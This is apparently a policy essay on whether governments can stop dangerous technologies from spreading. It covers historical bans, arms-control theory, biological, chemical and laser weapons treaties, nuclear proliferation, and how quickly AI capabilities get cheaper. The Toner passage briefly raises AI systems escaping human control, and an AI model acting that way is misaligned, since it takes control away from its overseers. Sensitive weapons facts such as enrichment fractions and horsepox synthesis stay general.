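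Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, are probably the best civilian example. They show that governments can remove a profitable technology from the world economy, though Suleyman mentions them to show that inventors cannot foresee harm. Countries phased out about 99% of ozone-depleting substances under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after a crackdown there. The conditions were unusually good because a few chemical companies made most of the product and could sell substitutes, and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating in the air. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible case that the group has yet to investigate.

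These examples show that prevention can work. They do not give a success rate, because nobody has a complete list of the successes or the failures.

### Long-run failure and the motives behind old bans

Many of the historical bans that failed did so only "in the long run", a standard almost no ban can meet. A ban that has held for fifty years may still break next year, and once it breaks it counts as a failure no matter how long it held.

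Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any finite obstacle as zero, so that a temporary pause seems to gain no time. The history of penicillin suggests that even an accidental delay can last for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses each year. If a valuable drug can go undeveloped for eleven years when nobody is resisting it, the economic forces behind new technologies are weaker than people assume when they call those technologies inevitable.

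Delay can also do harm, as Grace's own examples show. According to Grace, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed around 500,000 people a year worldwide. Whether a delay was worthwhile depends on what the technology would have done in the meantime.

Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, argues that most resistance to new techniques comes from people rationally defending their own interests rather than from blind attachment to tradition. In the past, firms could almost never adopt a method just because it was profitable, since some other institution usually had to approve it first. Josty (2026), in *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, similarly explains the Tokugawa limits on guns as a way to keep the samurai dominant. The English knitters and Ottoman copyists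 in the standard examples were also protecting their livelihoods.

A ban of this kind benefits a few people and harms nearly everyone else. Customers want the product, outsiders gain by supplying it, and the ban weakens when its sponsors lose power. Mokyr similarly expects change to come in bursts, because established interests hold a technique back and innovation may be unstoppable for a while once they lose. A ban on something that frightens the public has wider support, and some of the people who could break it may want it to last.

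Mokyr's account weakens the inference from the guild cases, but not the inference from the modern ones. The American controls on encryption and the missile regime served national security, and they leaked as well. A state that wants a weapon does not care whether the people trying to stop it have good motives.

### Which technologies states can control

If some bans hold and others leak, a forecast about a new technology has to rest on its particular features. The most systematic account of those features is Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), which studies arms control, meaning agreements between states to limit weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue that being dual-use explains very little, because almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. In their account, arms control depends instead on how a technology affects the information states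 need to trust each other.

A state that signs an arms-control agreement has to be able to detect cheating. How hard this is depends on distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers make them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carries, so rivals can count battleships from a distance. It is much harder to tell whether a laboratory culture of bacteria has a military use by looking at it.

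When outsiders cannot tell military from civilian uses at a distance, they need inspections, which reveal secrets. Inspections reveal more when a technology is more integrated, meaning that the armed forces and the civilian economy use it more widely. Cheap technologies with many uses are the most integrated. Inspectors at a nuclear enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or car industry, but inspectors checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones may learn how the country builds all its other drones, along with trade secrets that would help foreign competitors.

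The two features together give four situations.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to an agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | Agreement possible if states check from a distance or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone" where agreements almost never emerge (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

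To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time, so they counted 29 episodes. They judged that 23 strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral.

That tally is less impressive than it sounds, because the same two people scored the technologies and judged the fit, and more than half of the episodes fall in a single cell of the table, for distinguishable technologies with many uses. They also marked early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral because states had other reasons to avoid an agreement. A stricter scorer might have counted both as misses, since the theory gives agreements on such technologies modest prospects and none emerged.

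The detailed cases are more persuasive. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles. Better spy satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the change to differences between the rockets.

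Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites each did one job and were easy to identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, needed no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and commercial firms both relied on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that compliance with a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could "create an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

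Hostility between the superpowers does not explain this pattern well. In June 1979 they signed a missile treaty while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress, and in 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections of shorter-range missiles.

### Biological weapons

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, violated it almost from the start. In the 1970s Soviet officials set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed germ weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a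 senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Biology does badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's tests. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a plant can switch between them quickly. Germ weapons have only ever had a small place in armed forces, but since the 1950s biotechnology has become important to medicine, farming and industry. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. States spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets, which are almost exactly the detection and disclosure problems the theory describes.

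Even so, the convention exists, in a part of the table where the theory predicts no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe count this as moderate support for the theory because they consider a treaty without verification badly flawed. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since either no treaty or a weak one would confirm it.

Arms control may also be worth having even when states violate it. Trager (2022) makes this case in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, using the biological and chemical weapons conventions. In Trager's account, only Syria had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. This stigma forces a cheating state to work in secret, which makes it harder to train troops with the weapons or threaten anyone with them. Trager accepts that nobody can know how many biological weapons states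 would have built without the convention. The US State Department has continued to accuse Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, but no large-scale use of biological weapons in war has come to light since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War.

Restraint may have been easy for other reasons. Trager calls the biological and chemical treaties an easier case for arms control because some powerful states thought these weapons less effective than others they already had. The United States gave up its offensive germ programme in 1969, before the biological treaty existed, and could still rely on its nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and it still put an enormous secret effort into germ weapons. Low military value helps to explain why states signed the treaties, but it did not guarantee compliance.

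### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but it left states free to make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans development, production, stockpiling and use, and obliges members to destroy what they have. It has 193 members and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes. Inspectors confirmed that the United States destroyed the last of these stockpiles at a depot in Kentucky in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

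No other treaty has eliminated as much of an existing weapons stockpile as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it did not end chemical warfare. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American government's count. Syria joined the convention weeks later and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. A year later, according to the OPCW, a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma and killed 43. Islamic State made and used mustard gas. Britain blamed Russia for the nerve-agent attack on a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, and the United States has accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

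Together, these attacks killed far fewer people than the about 90,000 killed by gas in the First World War. This must be partly because gas has lost military value, since modern armies have protective equipment and more precise weapons. The Syrian attacks mostly hit civilians and lightly equipped rebels, against whom gas remained useful.

Chlorine shows the limits of control over a technology with ordinary uses. Water companies and factories need it in large amounts, so it is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose. But the treaty cannot keep chlorine away from a government that plans to attack with it.

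Civilian chemical production is hard to tell apart from weapons production, so Vaynman and Volpe expect a treaty to need intrusive inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has them. They note that chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect trade secrets. The compromise lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but the host may shield sensitive equipment. No member has made such a demand.

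Vaynman and Volpe's two tests cannot by themselves explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. They score modern biological and chemical technology the same, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart. Yet they place biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies that states can control with inspections, mainly because chemical weapons had a narrow role in armed forces, which was also true of biological weapons. Trager argues that states thought chemical weapons more useful on the battlefield and so had more reason to check on each other. Differences in what an inspector can measure probably mattered as well, since a secret batch of bacteria can be tiny and a militarily useful stock of nerve agent usually runs to tonnes.

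### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states agreed a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined. The ban came before any army had used such weapons widely, but the United States had already developed a rifle-mounted laser, which it dropped in 1995, and a Chinese company had offered a portable blinding laser, the ZM-87, for sale. No army has openly used blinding lasers in a war since the ban.

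Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, often cite the protocol banning blinding lasers as proof that states can outlaw a weapon in advance. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in a 2015 essay for the website Lawfare that it is a poor precedent. Armies could achieve most of what blinding lasers offered by other means. The ban was also narrow. Armies could keep using lasers to measure distance and guide bombs, and the ban does not cover blindness caused incidentally by those uses. Autonomous weapons could offer much larger advantages, and a ban would affect many more military systems.

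The American and Chinese projects suggest that blinding lasers had some military appeal, so Crootof's argument does not show that the protocol banned something worthless. But the comparison with autonomous weapons seems right. States gave up one use of a technology and kept all the others, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the technology entirely.

Lasers pass the first of Vaynman and Volpe's tests and fail the second. Laser weapons are easy to tell apart from civilian equipment such as surgical lasers, but lasers have many uses in both armies and industry, so inspections would expose a great deal. The theory predicts an agreement that states monitor without inspections, and the protocol has no inspections. This success is less clear because the protocol's most difficult distinction is between two military devices, a laser designed to blind and a rangefinder that could also do so, and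 neither test covers it. If compliance has been good, low demand and stigma probably explain it better than distinguishability does.

### From past failures to new technologies

Applying lessons from old technologies to new ones requires evidence about features like these, and for AI much of that evidence supports the pessimists. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the same system can serve an army or a company, its purpose may be visible only to someone who inspects its workings, and it is likely to spread so widely through the economy and the armed forces that states will refuse to let rivals look. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay argues for less pessimism about restraint but concedes that AI lacks several features that helped in the past. Abandoned projects often had a long and uncertain path with nothing profitable along the way, and a single institution often controlled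 them.

Vaynman and Volpe studied finished weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether governments can control a technology through its inputs.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour and stop trying to limit possession. The Geneva Protocol and the laser protocol already work largely this way. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can then respond only after someone has done the damage. That may be tolerable for a weapon that blinds a few soldiers, but much less so for an engineered virus.

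## How falling costs and copying weaken controls

Controls on a technology tend to work best while the technology is new, when few people know how to make it and those who do need money and equipment that are hard to hide. Then knowledge spreads, copies multiply, buyers blocked by the controls look for other suppliers, and the cost falls.

### How a control loses its grip

Secrecy cannot stop other people from having the same idea. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the encryption method now called RSA, and GCHQ kept it secret. Three MIT researchers independently discovered it in 1977 and published it, so British secrecy delayed public knowledge of the method by about four years.

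A capability is easier to reproduce once someone has shown that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. It matched OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

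DeepSeek published R1's weights, and a published file spreads much faster than a machine. The spinning mule that reached Philadelphia in 1783 was a single machine that needed a skilled person to assemble it. Anyone who downloads a model can pass on any number of identical copies, and the developer cannot recall them.

When a file costs almost nothing to copy, a single leak can defeat a control. Suppose that 20 organisations hold a secret file and that each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, over one year and 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, over five. The 2% is only an illustration, but at any rate above zero, the chance of keeping the file secret falls with each additional holder and each additional year.

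Controls also create business for suppliers that don't follow them, as American limits did for Chinese drone makers and foreign encryption firms. The companies that lose these sales then press their own government to relax the rules, so a control can end even if no one violates it.

Falling costs weaken controls further. More people can afford to try to build the technology, so there are more possible leaks and suppliers. Their projects also get smaller. Purchasing records and satellite photographs reveal a project that needs thousands of staff and a large building, but not one that fits on a desk. The government therefore has to watch more people, more closely, to get the same result.

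### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

How much falling costs weaken a control depends on the control's purpose. In AI, the cost of training the best model is rising by about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), and the largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes. But the cost of matching a given level of past performance is falling. Toner bases the distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets on these opposite trends.

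Controls can target the most advanced systems, which are becoming more expensive to build, or a fixed level of capability, which is becoming cheaper to reach. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced systems can look for the few organisations able to pay for them. In Toner's view, chip controls suit this aim because the clusters that train frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but the controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight in a basement. If the worry is a fixed capability, such as a model that could help a novice make smallpox in a garage, the older model is still good enough for that purpose after better ones exist.

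Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which technical advances keep reducing how much uranium a small bomb needs and how far someone has to enrich it. At first, inspectors can track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. As the requirements fall, they have to track more places, and eventually anyone who owns enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls become more intrusive and less effective.

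Soil contains about three parts per million of uranium, so the top metre of one hectare holds around 45 kilograms. Only 0.7% of that, about a third of a kilogram, is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough that someone could make a bomb. If a bomb needed only a hundredth of that amount, the top metre of a typical hectare of farmland would contain enough, although someone would still have to extract it.

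Toner notes that real bombs have not followed this path, and the thought experiment is meant to show why the nuclear record may be a poor guide to AI. Toner applies the argument only to misuse by people, not to the danger that AI systems might escape human control, where the most advanced systems matter most. This exemption may be temporary. If that danger begins at a particular level of ability, that level is also a fixed capability, and it will get cheaper to reach once someone has reached it.

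### Measuring the fall in cost

The argument depends on how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. The most detailed recent estimate is in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) summarises the method and results. Roodman used five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each one, he found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years.

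The cost of achieving a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. The annual fall was 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Roodman and Bye highlight a steeper fall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for four hundredths of a cent, about 725 times less. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold over that period.

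The cost in the example fell so fast partly because the example starts when that level of performance was new. Roodman and Bye found that cost falls about 75-fold a year at first and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. Costs can also fall suddenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

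All these figures are prices for running an existing model. They exclude the cost of training it, which matters a great deal to anyone starting from nothing. The prices may also be below cost, because AI companies with generous investors can sell at a loss. A group running a model on its own computers would get no such discount.

Roodman and Bye's way of counting cost does avoid the common mistake of judging a model's cost by its list price. AI companies charge by the token, a short chunk of text, and a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times more.

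Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of completing whole tests, and found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how cost changed over time among the models that offered the best performance for the money. Cost fell about 5-fold a year for GPQA Diamond and 12-fold for a mathematics test. For a software engineering test, they had only 13 data points, too few to rule out that cost had not fallen. Better algorithms cut costs about 3-fold a year, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest of the decline.

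The rate of decline also varies widely around the average. The cost of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI found an even wider range in 2025, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score, but that study compared prices per token.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline, with the price of a token at constant capability falling by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu combined 4,605 test scores into a single scale of capability and matched it to 21,024 listed prices. Half of the total change came in two months when notable new models went on sale, and the price index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

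Much of the gap comes from what each study tracks. Zhu's index describes the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach each score, which is what someone trying to evade a control would choose. But the cheapest prices in Zhu's data also fell more slowly than in theirs. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they cannot test Epoch's result.

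Zhu's work also raises a doubt about every estimate based on benchmarks. Six of the nine tests Zhu could check showed patterns consistent with their questions having leaked into the models' training data, and dropping those six roughly halved the estimated rate in two of three statistical treatments. A small, cheap model that has seen the questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. The cost of reaching a given score would then fall faster than the cost of the ability itself.

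### How long a price gap lasts

A simple formula turns these rates into waiting times. Suppose a task costs C today, its cost falls by a factor r every year, and a buyer has a budget B. After t years the task costs C divided by r to the power t. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a task costs a thousand times the buyer's budget and r is 13, the wait is 6.91 / 2.56, or about 2.7 years. A budget ten times smaller adds only another 0.9 years, because each tenfold difference takes the same time to close. This is why limits that work by making a capability expensive give less protection than the size of the price gap suggests.

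Applying the formula to other technologies requires care with the phrase "times faster". Roodman and Bye say that the cost of AI is falling 18 times faster than the cost of lithium batteries. They must be comparing logarithmic rates, because dividing AI's yearly factor of 13 by 18 gives 0.72, which would mean that batteries were getting more expensive. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is a logarithmic rate of ln(100)/33, or 0.14 a year. The rate for AI is ln(13), or 2.56, which is about 18 times as high. The yearly factor for batteries is therefore the eighteenth root of 13, about 1.15, and a thousandfold gap takes 18 times as long to close.

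| What is getting cheaper | Yearly factor r | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| A given AI test score, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 2.7 |
| The same, two years after a model first reaches it (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| A given AI test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 | 4.3 to 3.0 |
| Tokens of constant quality (Zhu) | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9 | 11 |
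| Computing | 1.5 | 16 |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15 | 48 |
| Electricity, in the century up to 1973 | 1.05 | 145 |

The comparison probably makes the fall in AI costs look too fast relative to the fall in computing costs. The AI data start in 2023, with rougher estimates before that, while the computing data cover about six decades and end in 2001. If the fall in AI costs slows over time, a short early period will show a faster decline than a long one.

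The formula also assumes a constant rate, and the slowdown affects some gaps more than others. If the rate falls evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then holds, a thousandfold gap on the day a capability appears still closes in about 2.7 years. If the gap is still a thousandfold when the capability is two years old, it takes another 4.5 years to close.

New capabilities may also start out more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because record-setting models are larger and reason for longer. If costs then fell 13-fold a year, a buyer with a fixed budget would wait about five months longer to afford each year's new capability than the previous year's at the low end of that range, and more than a year longer at the high end. So a steep fall in costs does not by itself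 mean that delays are getting shorter.

### Running a model and possessing one

GPT-5.6 Luna runs on OpenAI's servers, so its low price does not help an attacker if OpenAI refuses the request or closes the account. An open-weight model would suit an attacker better because no provider can cut off access to it. In a separate estimate for open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year among those offering the best value. At that rate, a thousandfold cost gap would close in about four and a half years.

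Someone also has to train the open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a group that could afford only a thousandth of the training cost would have to wait more than six years, or less if chips also get cheaper. But if any well-funded company trains such a model and publishes the weights, everyone else pays only to run it. Each new nuclear state, by contrast, has needed its own supply of enriched uranium or plutonium.

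In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. It measured the gap with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a combined index, and a ranking based on users' preferences. Toner had suggested that it often takes a couple of years for a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip. Epoch concluded that new frontier capabilities would probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

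That conclusion is somewhat too strong. A small model can learn to answer exam questions well and please users in short conversations. But breaking into a power company's network takes many steps, and a model that matches last year's leader on an exam may still fail partway through. However, a published model can also improve after its release, because anyone can train it further or connect it to better tools. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

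### What slows spread when costs fall

Access to information is often not enough to reproduce a technology. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded using published papers alone, and all the successful ones had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed from a building in the city in 1993 made no one ill because it was a harmless strain meant for vaccines.

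Some technologies also depend on equipment and accumulated manufacturing experience. China has been able to take apart Russian fighter engines since the 1990s, but it still needed decades and a great deal of money to make comparable ones reliably. Organisation can be as hard to acquire as equipment, since a small group cannot hire a workforce like that of the Soviet germ weapons programme without attracting attention.

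The formula can include such obstacles. Let F be the part of the cost that does not fall. The wait becomes

t = ln(C/(B − F)) / ln(r)

and if F is as large as the budget, the buyer never gets there. Suppose a group has $10,000 and needs $10 million worth of AI work at today's prices. With no other costs and a 13-fold yearly fall, it waits 2.7 years. If materials and equipment take $9,000 of the budget, it waits 3.6 years. If they cost $10,000, no fall in the price of AI will be enough. Modest fixed costs therefore hardly matter, but slightly larger ones can block a project completely.

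Fixed costs can fall over time. The world's only authorised stocks of live smallpox virus are in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. In 2017 news broke that Canadian researchers had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Guarding the two stocks no longer guarantees that nobody else can obtain smallpox, so control has shifted towards screening DNA orders.

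AI could also make practical skill less scarce by answering questions and helping find mistakes. According to Toner, OpenAI said in early 2025 that its models were close to giving novices real help in making known biological threats. Novices would still have to get the ingredients and do the lab work by hand, so the remaining obstacles are larger for biology than for hacking, where much of the work happens on a computer. As AI gets cheaper, the ability to hack should therefore spread sooner than the ability to make a virus.

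## How far nuclear weapons have spread

Nuclear weapons are the standard exception to the claim that powerful technologies always spread. In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and perhaps many more after that, because the cost of making them would fall by a factor of two to five. Only ten countries have ever built them, and nine have them today.

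### Forecasts and outcomes

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) collects dozens of forecasts, including McNamara's memorandum, from six decades of declassified American intelligence and English-language scholarship. The best known is Kennedy's, made a month after the memorandum. Asked at a news conference whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

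| Forecast | What it anticipated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1946 | First Soviet test between 1950 and 1953 | 1949 |
| US intelligence, 1957 | No Chinese test until after 1967 | 1964 |
| McNamara, 1963 | Eight new nuclear states within a decade | Two (China and Israel); India and South Africa followed later |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 nuclear states by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six in 1970; seven in 1975, counting India |
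| US intelligence, 1966 | An Indian test in 1967 | 1974 |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Eight |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries with the means and the motive | Two (Pakistan and South Africa) |

Forecasts of how many countries would have nuclear weapons were nearly all too high, and Beaton's was four times the actual number. Forecasts of when countries would get them were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. Five days before the first Soviet test in 1949, American analysts issued a report that still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb. They also expected India's first test seven years before it happened.

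Forecasters had named every country that built a bomb as a suspect beforehand, but they had also named many that never built one. Yusuf calculates that the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009 if every leading suspect had built a bomb. The worst errors concerned Sweden, Japan and West Germany, each of which forecasters at some point thought certain to arm. Yusuf blames forecasters for assuming that countries able to build a bomb would decide to do so. By Beaton's estimate, Canada had been able to build one since 1957 and had not done so, yet Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it was able.

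Every forecast Yusuf reviewed accepted that nuclear weapons would keep spreading, and even the optimists hoped only to slow the spread. The CIA's 1975 study concluded that the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts", which is containment rather than prevention. In 2009, Yusuf guessed that the group of nuclear-armed countries would be much the same in 2020. This proved right, as no country has joined the group since North Korea in 2006.

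Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who worked on nonproliferation, defends Kennedy in the lecture notes *Thinking about the Next Arms Race* (2020), arguing that he wanted to warn people, not to make a prediction. On this view, Kennedy described what would happen if governments did nothing, but they then agreed to a partial test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The transcript supports this reading, because Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and gave his figures as what might happen if that effort failed.

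Kennedy's forecast for 1975 assumed that the test-ban talks would fail. They didn't, so it is unfair to call him wrong, but we can't know whether he would have been right. The treaty he got was also weaker than the one he wanted. It still allowed underground tests, France and China refused to sign it, and China tested a bomb 14 months later. The same defence doesn't apply to the CIA's 1975 list, because analysts drew it up when the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already been in force for five years.

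### Countries that built, inherited or gave up the bomb

| Country | First test, or first weapon if it came earlier | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear state |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Recognised nuclear state |
| Britain | 1952 | Recognised nuclear state |
| France | 1960 | Recognised nuclear state; joined in 1992 |
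| China | 1964 | Recognised nuclear state; joined in 1992 |
| Israel | About 1967; has never confirmed having weapons | Never joined |
| India | 1974; declared itself a nuclear power in 1998 | Never joined |
| South Africa | About 1980 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s; tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

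South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six, took them apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and told the world about them only in 1993.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons they inherited when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The last warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996, sooner than some commentators had expected. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, which gives other governments less reason to disarm in exchange for such a promise.

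By most counts, roughly 30 countries have at least explored nuclear weapons. Ten built them and about 20 did not. The counts vary because scholars disagree about what qualifies as a programme, since a government may commission a study without building anything. Sweden did serious design work and stopped in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival programmes around 1990, and Libya surrendered its equipment in 2003. Others had no choice. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

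### The treaty and the measures around it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only members that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep nuclear weapons. The others agree not to acquire them, and in exchange the armed states promise to pursue disarmament and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

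The promise of peaceful technology is the bargain's weak point, because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. Reactor fuel enriched to 5% uranium-235 contains 19, and weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, contains about 0.1. Most of the work of enrichment goes into removing the first 120 or so atoms of uranium-238. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore done about three-quarters of the work of making bomb material, and a country with uranium enriched to 60% has done about 99%. Sokolski thinks Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, gave would-be bomb makers plutonium technology much sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

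The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares its nuclear material and plants. Inspectors then compare the records with their own measurements and samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing (25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium).

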